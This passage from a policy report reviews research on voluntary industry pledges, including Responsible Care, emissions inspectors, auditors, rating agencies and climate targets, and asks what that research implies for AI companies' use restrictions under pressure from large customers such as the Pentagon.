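Such a comparison can understate or overstate a programme's effect. If companies join because they find pollution hard to reduce and want help, members will look bad even if the help works. If they join because they were going to clean up anyway, the programme will get credit for improvements it did not cause. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, criticise King and Lenox on these grounds and try to correct the problem. They also object to King and Lenox's use of plants' own reports of changes in output, which they say are so unreliable that a plant whose output fell by 20 per cent might report the ratio of new output to old as 0.8, 8 or 80.

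Their solution uses instrumental variables, which are factors that make a company more likely to join but don't otherwise affect pollution at the plant under study. For example, local politics in New Jersey might force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Dow would then be more likely to join Responsible Care, because it would already have to do some of the required work and joining would cost it less. Membership would cover all of Dow's plants, including one in Louisiana that faces no such local pressure. If companies that join for such reasons have cleaner plants in places like Louisiana, the programme is probably the cause.

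The method needs other instruments for companies with only one plant, so Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used membership of the trade association before Responsible Care existed and the share of firms in the same branch of the industry that took part in the programme.

The final version of the study, published in 2013, covers 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. It also raised pollution relative to the size of the plant's operations by 15.1 per cent. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the estimated 15.9 per cent increase equals roughly four years of that decline.

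The size of this effect is less certain than its direction. An earlier version of the paper, covering 2,735 plants, found no average effect in most of its calculations and a 7 to 9 per cent increase in pollution in some. A small group of plants cut their pollution because of the programme, but a much larger group increased it. Simply comparing members with non-members would have been misleading. Between 1990 and 2000, toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8 per cent a year at members' plants and by 2.6 per cent at other plants, but this difference disappeared once the analysis allowed for differences between the plants and for the companies' reasons for joining.

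If Dow's engineers learn something under local pressure in New Jersey and apply it in Louisiana, that pressure affects the Louisiana plant directly, but the instrumental-variable method wrongly attributes the change to Responsible Care. This error would make the programme look better than it is, so it is unlikely to explain a finding that members polluted more.

A promise to cut pollution could increase it by reducing outside pressure. Members may face fewer inspections, and environmental groups may be slower to organise boycotts or lobby for stricter rules. A company that gets this protection by joining, and keeps it even if it neglects the work, has less reason to spend money on cleaner equipment. Something similar could happen with the Seoul commitments on AI, which also carry no penalty.

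### Why accidents fell when pollution did not

After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the US national commission recommended that oil drillers set up a programme modelled on Responsible Care. At the time, nobody had tested whether Responsible Care prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran later did so in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, which covered 2,963 chemical plants over the same years as their pollution study. They counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital.

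There were 304 such accidents. Members looked more dangerous, since 1.59 per cent of their plants had one in a typical year, compared with 1.12 per cent of other plants. To separate the effect of the programme from the effect of who joined it, the study used one instrument, the share of a company's toxic emissions made up of "hazardous air pollutants". US law requires companies to cut these whether or not they belong to any programme, so a company that emits a lot of them can follow Responsible Care's pollution code at little extra cost and gain good publicity by joining. The equipment used to cut them burns or absorbs gases before they leave the plant. It does little to prevent falls or explosions, so the share should have no direct effect on accidents.

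Membership of the programme prevented an estimated 2.99 accidents a year per 100 members' plants, a reduction of 69 per cent. The estimated reduction was 86 per cent for accidents that the programme's safety codes addressed most directly. The estimated reduction in fatal accidents alone was not statistically significant.

There are reasons to doubt that the effects are this large. The main estimates are only just significant at the 10 per cent level, the loosest conventional threshold. They also imply that without the programme, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants each year, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants. That is a big gap, even though members ran more hazardous operations. When the same researchers instead matched members' plants with similar non-members' plants, they still found a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, which they estimated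 saved $180 million a year.

Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two outcomes to their costs and financial returns. A company that has fewer accidents pays less in liability and insurance, and it can often reduce accidents through management attention, which Responsible Care supplied. Chief executives signed the annual reports and heard from their peers at regional meetings, plants audited their own safety, and workers had good reason to cooperate. Cutting toxic emissions usually means buying equipment or redesigning a process, and companies often earned nothing from it because several of the chemicals were unregulated.

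If this explanation is right, a voluntary programme helps companies do what already serves their interests but does little when keeping the promise costs them money. Keeping a use restriction under pressure from a large customer costs money because the company has to give up the order. The good result on accidents is therefore weak evidence that unenforced pledges survive such pressure.

The programme's effect on accidents may also have faded. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, ran a similar analysis for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest the programme may have helped mainly in its early years or that the rest of the industry caught up.

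### Adding outside auditors

*Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that by 2002 US law already required 75 per cent of the original Responsible Care commitments, up from 13 per cent in 1988. Most of the original programme was therefore no longer voluntary, and some companies began to distance themselves from Responsible Care. In response, the association made third-party certification compulsory, with accredited outside auditors checking each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants. Audits began to count in 2005, every member had to complete a first round by the end of 2007, and certificates had to be renewed every three years.

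Andrew King writes in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal government report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible Care achieve its promise. Later measurements do not show that the programme achieved its promise, at least for emissions and accidents.

Both main studies use difference-in-differences, comparing the change at members' plants after 2005 with the change at other plants over the same years. This removes any trend that the two groups share, such as the general decline in emissions. In the published version of the emissions study, Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, examined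 1,136 plants over the same period and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. Both results held when the researchers allowed for companies' reasons for joining.

The most likely reason is that auditors check whether a company has a management system, meaning procedures for setting goals, checking progress and correcting problems, and do not require any particular level of emissions. An auditor can confirm that a company has a plan for reducing a pollutant without learning whether the plan works. For accidents, Li and colleagues suggest that companies already had enough reason of their own to follow safety rules, so an auditor added no pressure.

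Certification may still have had benefits that these studies could not detect. In the 2013 draft of the emissions study, members' emissions fell faster than other plants' in 2009 and 2010, which might mean that audits take years to have an effect, although the average over the whole period was not significant. The draft also left out plants that joined or left the association, so if audits drove out a careless company, the result would not have shown the improvement in the membership.

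Research on ISO 14001, an international environmental management standard that also relies on outside audits, is more encouraging. Vidovic and colleagues cite two studies, by Potoski and Prakash and by Toffel, in which certified plants cut pollution more than uncertified ones. Responsible Care modelled its certification on that standard, so the auditing method alone cannot explain the different results. Companies that volunteer for an audit may do so because they intend to improve, whereas Responsible Care required audits of every member. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities now undergo third-party audits, which shows how widely the association applies the requirement but not whether it works.

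### Expulsion, and trading partners who insist

Other trade associations have gone further than the chemical manufacturers. Nash's 2002 review, *Industry Codes of Practice*, compares the environmental codes of several US industries. The table compares two of these codes with Responsible Care as it stood around 2000, before certification became compulsory, and adds the nuclear operators' institute, which King and Lenox describe.

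| Programme | Who checked compliance | What happened to members that fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care (chemical manufacturers) | Members graded themselves; an outside review was optional | Private contact and offers of help; from 2000, a ranking for members to see; no expulsions |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | Outside auditors visited every member every three years | Suspensions, and 12 memberships ended for refusing outside checks |
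| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textile makers) | Members described their own efforts | Joining was optional, and about a third of the association's members took part |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (nuclear plant operators) | The institute, with a government regulator behind it | The institute twice passed its findings to the regulator, which ordered one shutdown |

The chemical distributors' association showed that a trade body can expel members and survive. In 1992 it suspended several companies that missed the self-assessment deadline, and all of them later complied and rejoined. In 1995 it ended the memberships of three companies that refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer, and it ended nine more after it began requiring on-site audits in 1998. It did not publish the names, so the companies it removed lost little standing with the public.

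Expulsion of this kind should reduce adverse selection, because a company with something to hide has to accept scrutiny or leave. Nash called for studies of whether it also makes the remaining members cleaner. Even in the chemical manufacturers' association, where the pressure was mild, some companies reportedly resigned after 1996, when the board began to learn the names of lagging companies and urge them to do more.

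The distributors were stricter largely because of their suppliers. Chemical manufacturers had promised under Responsible Care to check how distributors handled their products, and their contracts let them inspect distributors' sites. A distributor might face a different inspection from each supplier, so a single outside audit that all of them would accept was less trouble, and any distributor that failed to offer one risked losing business. A group of manufacturers later requested and paid for a tougher check on sites that handled especially hazardous chemicals. Reviewers would watch how workers unloaded a truck as well as check whether the company had a written procedure.

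Large customers pushed the manufacturers in the same direction. In 1999 Ford and General Motors announced that their direct suppliers would have to obtain ISO 14001 certification. The chemical association argued that Responsible Care was at least as good, but Ford was sceptical of the programme's review procedure and insisted on an independent auditor early in the negotiations.

There is some evidence that companies police their partners more firmly than themselves. Nash reports a 1995 study of 16 medium-sized chemical companies, some of which said that Responsible Care had changed little in their own plants, while others had reorganised their environmental work around it. Yet all 16 had begun auditing the carriers that transported their chemicals, and a few had stopped using distributors that did not meet their standards. Nash suggests, as an untested hypothesis, that codes may work best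 when large, well-known businesses impose them on their trading partners.

Under that hypothesis, buyer dependence plays a different role than it does in a dispute over an exemption. A supplier that depends on a customer is likely to keep a safety rule if the customer insists on it, and the threat of lost business can replace a fine or an expulsion. Nash's cases cannot show what happens when the customer wants the rule dropped, because Ford and the chemical manufacturers were asking for more care.

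### A regulator behind the programme

The most successful programme in this literature, that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), had the backing of the US government. INPO is the US nuclear industry's own safety body. In a 1994 book on nuclear safety since the Three Mile Island accident, Joseph Rees judged that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox accept this judgement and use it to explain why the chemical programme did worse.

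There were fewer nuclear operators than chemical manufacturers. Government regulation also limited competition among them, so a company that spent money on safety was less likely to lose business to one that did not. INPO could take a stubborn member's case to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that can close a plant. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO rarely needed the commission's help, but members knew it could ask for it.

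This matches what the models of pledges would predict, but the evidence is thinner than for Responsible Care because it rests on one scholar's account of a single industry. The nuclear operators had all three advantages at once, so we cannot tell from their success which one mattered most.

King and Lenox conclude that programmes may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders". They suggest that government agencies, independent certifiers, the press or campaign groups could fill this role. Outsiders have no rivals to favour and no members to lose, but they must know enough to judge each company's conduct. Later studies of certification suggest that this knowledge is especially important, since the outside auditors in Responsible Care examined procedures and not results.

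INPO could call on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission because both wanted safer reactors. When the customer asking for an exemption is the government, both that backing and the threat of new laws may be missing.

### The missing customer

None of these studies includes a dominant customer who asks a member to break its promise, so the statistics measure neglect of the codes. A company can neglect a code for years without making a decision that its managers, staff or critics would notice, whereas someone must approve a specific request for an exemption.

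The promises also differ in how easy they are to break. Responsible Care set no level of emissions, so a member whose pollution rose had not necessarily broken any rule. The studies show that joining did not lead companies to pollute less, but they do not show that companies broke their word. Outsiders can more easily hold a company to a ban on a particular use, such as tracking people without their consent, provided they can find out what the customer is doing. When no one is pressing the company to drop it, such a ban might therefore last longer than Responsible Care's record suggests. The chemical data do not show how much money it would take to change that.

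The method also becomes harder to use as an industry gets smaller. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in concentrated industries nearly every firm tends to join a programme at about the same time, which leaves researchers with no outsiders to compare. Frontier AI has this problem because the leading US developers signed the White House commitments within months of one another. There are also too few of them to provide a sample like the chemical industry's thousands of plants.

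## Studies of inspectors, auditors and raters who depend on their customers

Vehicle inspectors, financial auditors and credit rating agencies often face the customer pressure that was missing from the chemical industry. They are paid by the customers they assess, who usually want a favourable verdict. The people who need an accurate one, such as regulators, investors and people exposed to vehicle exhaust, seldom pay for it. Researchers have measured how much the customer's payment affects the verdict.

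### Car owners who want to pass

New York State requires emissions tests for cars and licenses private businesses, mostly repair shops, petrol stations and dealers, to carry them out. The state also fixes the price, at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so a station can't attract customers by charging less, but it can by passing their cars. The station gains most from the repair work that follows, which can be worth more than $2,000 a year per car. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) found that owners whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return to the same station the next year.

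The study covered 28 million car tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010. The researchers could not observe fraud directly, so they looked for pass rates higher than a car's make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood would predict. They then checked whether pass rates rose with the number of rival stations within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks. On average, each extra rival raised the pass rate by 0.09 percentage points. Only 7 per cent of cars failed, so this is about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising until a station had five or six rivals.

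Stations in crowded areas might pass more cars for reasons other than fear of losing customers, so Bennett and colleagues compared groups of stations and cars that should respond differently if that fear is the cause.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival nearby (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All stations and cars | +0.09 |
| Stations that test only their owner's fleet | No increase |
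| Cars from 2000 or earlier | +0.25 |
| Cars from 2001 or later | No effect |
| Established stations | +0.07 |
| Stations open for a year or less | +0.29 |
| Ordinary cars | +0.11 |
| Luxury cars | No significant effect |

Fleet stations belong to organizations such as police departments and utilities, and have no outside customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars are less inclined to switch stations, so a station risks less by failing their cars.

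Competition raised pass rates only for older cars, which suggests how mechanics cheated. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the memory of the car's computer, but this also resets a set of self-check indicators. The rules allow two unset indicators on cars from 1996 to 2000 but only one on later cars, so the trick works much better on the older ones.

New stations were stricter than established ones when they had no rivals, but each rival reduced strictness four times as much at new stations as at established ones. Nearly three quarters of the new stations closed within two years, and they could not attract customers with an introductory price.

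Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more cars would have failed over the four years if no station had had a rival nearby. That is a small share of 28 million, but the worst 1 per cent of cars produce about a fifth of all car emissions. Pass rates rose with competition even though the state enforced its rules. In 2010 it audited every station at least once, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The researchers caution that they cannot prove cause and effect, because stations choose where to open. Their estimate also does not cover all the cheating, since a station with no close rival may be lenient too. Earlier studies of an older tailpipe test, in New York, California and Mexico, estimated that stations fraudulently passed between 20 and 50 per cent of the cars that should have failed.

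Competition may also encourage companies to cheat on standards for their own products. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of cheating by carmakers. The study used emissions data more reliable than laboratory tests, which Volkswagen had rigged its cars to recognise. Carmakers cheated more when they faced fiercer competition, measured by their market share and the number of similar models on sale. This case is closer to a company's own pledge than a roadside inspection is, but no single buyer was asking Volkswagen to cheat.

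### Changing who pays the auditor

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered the plants most likely to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three consecutive years at the same plant, and the regulator could decertify dishonest auditors. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost around 40,000. Many auditors were evidently reporting readings they had not taken.

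Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants subject to these audits in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities and, by lot, placed about half of them under new rules for two years:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
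- A central fund, not the plant, paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The researchers also re-checked a sample of plants still under the old rules and found that 29 per cent of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit. For fine particles in smoke, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants were over the limit, but the re-checks found that 59 per cent were. Auditors put 73 per cent of these readings between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while only 19 per cent of the re-checked readings fell in that range.

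Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report compliance falsely. Some firms worked under both sets of rules, and they reported more violations at plants where the fund paid them, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with better ones. The improvement was incomplete, as 39 per cent of the particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the re-checks.

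The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator's use of penalties, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from accurate reports. The regulator rarely threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity for a small violation, but it took such steps in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

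Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial cannot show how much each one contributed. They also doubt that some of the changes would work alone. Without re-checks, an auditor could pocket the higher fee or take a bribe, and if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in work. The best evidence on a single change is a jump in reported pollution at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began, but that comparison was not randomised. The trial also lasted only two years, and re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. By a tentative estimate, the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth about $7,300.

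In every auditing market Duflo and colleagues know of, the audited party hires its own auditor. They count ISO 14001 certification, the model for Responsible Care's audits, among these markets, so this arrangement may be another reason those audits did so little.

### Large clients of accounting firms

Shareholders rely on an auditor to say whether a company's accounts are sound, but the company pays the auditor. If dependence on fees makes auditors lenient, they should be most lenient with the clients that pay them most. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does Size Matter?*, tested this on 6,747 US companies audited by the largest international accounting firms. They examined local offices because the average client made up about 8 per cent of the sales audited by its local office, while no client made up more than 0.2 per cent of the sales audited by a whole firm. If a local office lost a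 big client, it could lose staff and its partners could lose income.

The study first examined warnings that a company might not survive another year, which can drive a client to another auditor. Among 2,439 companies with losses or negative cash flow, 224 received one. Clients that mattered more to their auditor's local office were somewhat more likely to be warned. By the study's measure, an extra ten percentage points of the office's business raised the odds by about 13 per cent, although this result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

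The second test concerned accruals, the adjustments that separate reported profit from cash received, which managers can use to make profits look better or worse. In a sample of 4,952 companies, the offices' more important clients had smaller unexplained accruals, and the result was clearly significant. This suggests that auditors gave those clients less freedom.

Reynolds and Francis attribute auditors' strictness with big clients to fear of lawsuits and damaged reputation. They calculate that a claim for a 10 per cent fall in the value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the big accounting firms. A big client pays a larger fee but also exposes the auditor to a much larger loss if the accounts prove false.

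The study did not measure lawsuits, so this explanation rests on the pattern of results. Reynolds and Francis also had to estimate fees from clients' sales, and their data cover only 1996. More importantly, they assume that auditors treat small clients objectively. If auditors were lenient with everyone, as they were in Gujarat, comparing large and small clients would not reveal it. Later research on large audit clients has had mixed results.

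Chen, Sun and Wu (2010), in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, studied how often individual auditors in China issued modified opinions, which express some reservation about a company's accounts. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue one to a client that was important to them. From 2001 to 2004, after legal and regulatory changes gave investors more protection, they were more likely to do so. An analysis of official penalties supported the finding. Chen and colleagues conclude that the reforms led auditors to give more weight to the consequences of a bad audit than to an important client's fees. But the effect on individual auditors differed from the effect on their offices, and other things were changing in China over the same years.

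The reforms do not seem to have removed the problem everywhere. Su and Wu, in *Client Following Former Audit Partners and Audit Quality*, studied Chinese audit partners who moved to a new firm between 2001 and 2013 and brought clients with them. Clients who followed a partner by choice were significantly less likely to receive a modified report than the new firm's other clients. They were also less likely to receive one than clients who moved because regulators had punished their old firm. Su and Wu attribute this to close ties between partner and client where regulators and the public are not paying attention. Chen, Li and Chi, in *Client importance and audit quality*, used unpublished data on the corrections that auditors required and likewise found lower audit quality for partners' more important clients in China. Stricter law seems to help most where audits are likely to be checked.

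### Credit ratings for large issuers

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors paid for ratings until the 1970s, but now the company issuing the debt pays. It typically pays only if the agency publishes the rating, and it can take its next deal to a competitor. The arrangement came under scrutiny after 2007 and 2008, when the agencies downgraded thousands of securities backed by mortgages and other loans, some by as many as ten grades.

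Investors seem to have suspected that the largest issuers got better ratings than they deserved. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) compares mortgage-backed securities from large and small issuers. Banks divide these securities into tranches, or slices, which bear losses in a set order. During the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher interest on large issuers' tranches than on similar tranches from small issuers, even when the tranches were rated AAA, the top rating. The large issuers' securities also lost more of their value later. This evidence is indirect, since it relies on what investors thought the securities were worth, and large issuers may have differed from small ones in other ways.

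In *Structured Debt Ratings*, Efing and Hau (2015) compared ratings directly with the quality of the underlying loans. They measured how much business each issuer gave Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, the three main agencies, between 1999 and 2011. Bank of America, for example, gave Standard & Poor's 76 per cent more business than Fitch, while Royal Bank of Scotland gave the two about the same. This variation let them separate an agency's dependence on an issuer from the issuer's general quality. They also controlled for overdue loans, cash reserves and guarantees.

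Their sample contained 1,404 pairs of a deal and an agency. To compare whole deals, they converted each rating into the extra interest that investors typically charge for debt with that rating, and averaged it across the deal's tranches. An agency that did one standard deviation more business with an issuer gave ratings that implied 41 per cent less extra interest than the average deal. All three agencies favoured issuers that gave them more business. The favours were larger for complex deals with many tranches, which outsiders find harder to check, and during the boom, when few loans were defaulting.

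Efing and Hau had no separate measure of the correct rating, so their results show only that agencies treated some issuers better than others. Most of the deals were European. An issuer might also send more business to an agency that was already generous, which would still reward lenient agencies.

Efing and Hau cite a US Justice Department lawsuit that describes how commercial staff could influence ratings. According to the department, a 2004 memorandum at Standard & Poor's gave a role in discussions of rating criteria to "Client Value Managers", who handled the commercial relationship with clients.

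As in Gujarat, who pays for an assessment seems to affect its result. Efing and Hau report that Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2013) compared Moody's with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers instead of issuers. The subscriber-paid ratings were more accurate and responded sooner to trouble. Duflo and colleagues cite a similar comparison by Strobl and Xia of an issuer-paid and an investor-paid agency that rated the same companies. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake. Neither comparison was randomised, so the agencies may also have differed in their methods or staff.

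According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn found that ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the bond market, so more competition did not make the agencies stricter.

### Why large customers sometimes face stricter treatment

US auditors treated large clients more strictly, while rating agencies treated large issuers more gently, although both were paid by the companies they judged. The most likely reason is the penalty for being caught. Shareholders who lose money can sue an auditor, and their losses are greater when the client is larger, so the penalty rises with the fee. Rating agencies mainly had their reputation to lose, and few ratings looked wrong during the boom. The Chinese results fit this explanation best, because the same profession reversed its treatment of important clients after the law changed.

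After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put the auditors of public companies under an oversight body but left the rating agencies' business largely alone. The Money and Banking commentary *Credit ratings and conflicts of interest* concludes that the rules to keep auditors independent seem to be working, while rating agencies still have conflicts of interest. Part of the conflict comes from other services that agencies sell to the companies they rate. In 2015 Moody's earned $2.3 billion from ratings and $1.2 billion from other services.

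A fine or lawsuit makes a large customer's request less attractive only if someone is likely to detect the breach and the cost grows with the size of the order. Gujarat's regulator, for example, could disqualify dishonest auditors, but it considered the audits so unreliable that it barely reviewed them.

In these studies, inspectors and raters were also most lenient where their judgement was hardest to check. New York's stations favoured owners of older cars, for which the rules were looser, and the rating agencies were most generous with the most complicated deals. This is another reason to expect a ban on a named activity to outlast a vaguer promise, since a supplier that gives way on vague wording can tell itself and others that it has applied the rule.

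The evidence on competition is less clear. In New York, going from no nearby rival to one had the largest effect, which suggests that a single substitute supplier can put a pledge under pressure. But having fewer suppliers does not guarantee strictness. All three main rating agencies favoured the issuers that gave them the most business, and a customer in a market with three suppliers still has two alternatives. Duflo and colleagues think that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives because their reputations are worth more, but they add that recent US history shows concentration alone is not enough.

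### When a supplier judges its own customer

An AI company deciding whether a customer's plan breaks its use restriction is in a similar position to these inspectors. It depends on the customer's money, and its staff must interpret a rule that the customer wants to read loosely. It can also lose more than the contract in question, just as a New York station that fails a car can lose years of repair work. Such pressure can work without any threat, as it did in the laboratory markets where sellers with only two buyers lowered their prices from the start.

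The New York results suggest that a supplier will give way most readily to a customer who can easily leave, and that a newcomer short of customers will give way sooner than an established company. But each car owner was a tiny part of a station's business. Large issuers of debt are more like a defence ministry, because each could move a large amount of business at once.

An auditor or rating agency sells its judgement, which loses value if people stop trusting it. An AI company sells a model, which works just as well for most customers after the company exempts one of them from its pledge. The company therefore has less to lose commercially from leniency, unless its customers care about the pledge for other reasons. It can also rewrite its own pledge, whereas an inspector must apply a rule set by someone else. The inspection studies measure hidden leniency, so they cannot show how often a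 company would openly change its standard.

Liability would probably restrain a supplier less than it restrains an auditor. Shareholders can sue an auditor for losses that grow with the size of the client. The people most likely to suffer from an exemption for surveillance may never learn of it, and they have no contract with the supplier, so they would struggle to bring a similar claim. A large military order could therefore increase the supplier's reward for giving way without increasing the penalty by much.

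A company can copy some of the Gujarat reforms. It can assign decisions on exemptions to staff whose pay and promotion do not depend on sales, and keep account managers out of those decisions. It can also have outsiders re-check a random sample of the customer's uses, if the customer allows them to see enough. These steps separate payment from judgement within the company, but the company still receives the customer's money, and its executives can overrule the staff who decide. A company cannot copy the random assignment of auditors, because the customer chooses its supplier.

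The Gujarat trial, like the nuclear operators' institute, had a willing regulator behind it. A legislature, a court or an oversight body outside the agency would have to require the independent checks when the customer is a government agency.

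## Measurements of what a broken pledge costs in reputation

What an AI company loses by exempting one powerful customer from a safety pledge depends on whether its other customers, staff and investors find out, care and act. Researchers have measured such losses by studying share prices after bad news and checking who noticed when companies missed public targets. For the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, there are also daily counts of people installing and deleting chatbots.

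### Share prices after chemical accidents

An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a company's value. The researcher uses past prices to work out how the company's shares usually move with the market. Suppose they move 1.2 per cent for every 1 per cent the market moves. If the market falls 1 per cent when the news comes out and the shares fall 3 per cent, the market explains 1.2 percentage points of the fall. Economists call the other 1.8 points the abnormal return and attribute it to the news. They often add up abnormal returns over several days, in case investors react slowly. The method works only if no other important news about the company arrives in those days.

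Barnett and King used this method to measure how much one chemical company's accident costs its rivals. They studied 92 accidents between 1980 and 2000, each of which injured or killed someone. They left out Bhopal because it was so extreme, and they left out 15 accidents that coincided with other company news. For each accident, they estimated normal share movements from the year before and added up the abnormal returns over five days.

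The company responsible lost about 1.4 per cent of its value after an average accident, which injured three or four workers. If a worker died, it lost a further 2.6 per cent. Large companies lost much less. For a company worth $10 billion, 1.4 per cent is $140 million, and the profit on a very large order could exceed that.

Before Bhopal, rivals in the same branch of the industry lost about 0.3 per cent after an average accident. In the five years after Bhopal, they lost about 1.1 per cent. Investors had reason to worry about the whole industry. One insurance broker said at the time that Bhopal had given insurers an excuse to refuse cover to any business that handled chemicals. After Responsible Care began, rivals' losses became negligible.

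The programme seems to have worked by softening the response to members' accidents. When a member had an accident, other companies lost less than before, whether or not they belonged to the programme. Barnett and King suggest that openness was the reason, since members gave thousands of plant tours and helped one another in emergencies, but they did not measure this directly. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that members had fewer serious accidents, so investors may instead have had good reason to worry less.

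The comparison over time rests on limited data. Only about a fifth of the observations come from before Responsible Care, and 4 per cent from before Bhopal. Barnett and King checked whether the memory of Bhopal had faded, and found no sign that this explained the result.

These results are a weak deterrent to a company thinking of breaking a pledge. If the public cannot tell companies apart, rivals share the damage to reputation when one of them breaks its pledge. An industry can also regain investors' confidence without cutting pollution faster than outsiders, as the chemical companies did. Finally, investors were reacting to an accident rather than a broken pledge, and they may have feared lawsuits and new regulations without caring what the company had pledged.

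### Climate targets that companies missed or dropped

A missed target, unlike an explosion, becomes news only if somebody checks. In *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, Lu, Kim and Jiang checked 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020.

| What the company reported about its 2020 target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Met it | 633 | 61% |
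| Missed it | 88 | 8% |
| Nothing | 320 | 31% |

In 2017 Finnair, Finland's national airline, promised to cut its carbon intensity by about 17 per cent from 2013 levels by 2020. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), Finnair's 2020 financial statements did not mention that target and gave new ones for 2025 and 2045.

Companies that missed their targets seldom publicized the failure. Lu and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies. Of these, 26 acknowledged a shortfall, and only 16 did so in plain words such as "missing". None of the 88 issued a press release about missing its target. The news media covered three of the failures, all at companies that had already admitted them, and none of the 320 targets that disappeared.

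Lu and colleagues also found no significant change after the failures in share prices, trading volumes, shareholder proposals, the tone of news coverage or environmental scores. Yet when companies announced new targets, the media reported them widely and rating agencies viewed them favorably.

Investors may not have known about the failures, which Lu and colleagues think may explain the result, or they may have known and not cared. The method might also have missed a penalty, because a company that stops mentioning a target gives investors no particular day on which to react, and 88 failures may be too few to reveal a small effect. The researchers suggest that companies report on their targets on a fixed date, as they do with earnings, and that independent organisations track the results.

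No customer asked these companies to miss their targets. But a supplier that grants an exemption in a confidential contract is in much the same position as a company whose target disappeared, because outsiders have no announcement to react to.

### Consumers after OpenAI's Pentagon agreement

OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon was far more visible. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026) reported that Anthropic lost its contract on 27 February 2026 and that OpenAI announced its own deal hours later. According to Fortune (2026), users spread the message "Cancel ChatGPT" and posted guides to moving to Claude. Some called OpenAI opportunistic because its chief executive, Sam Altman, had supported Anthropic's position before signing.

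Neither company had publicly traded shares at the time, so the best available measurements are of app use. In *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War*, Lee (2026) reports US data from the measurement firm Sensor Tower. On Saturday 28 February, ChatGPT uninstalls were almost four times the previous day's, and one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude's downloads rose by 37 per cent on the Friday and 51 per cent on the Saturday, when it reached first place in Apple's US App Store. On 2 March its US downloads overtook ChatGPT's for the first time.

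These percentages compare one day with the day before and do not show how many people left. Usage fell less than the removals suggest. ChatGPT's daily US users fell by 13 per cent on the Saturday and 5 per cent on the Sunday, but Lee puts the drop from the previous week at 2 per cent. Visits to its website fell further, by 17 per cent from the previous week.

ChatGPT was back in first place in the App Store about ten days later, according to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT returns to the top of the App Store*. Removals of the app stayed high for longer. They were 413 per cent higher in March than a year earlier, and 132 per cent higher in April, according to Sensor Tower figures cited by Futurism. Some of that increase would have happened anyway if ChatGPT had more users than the year before.

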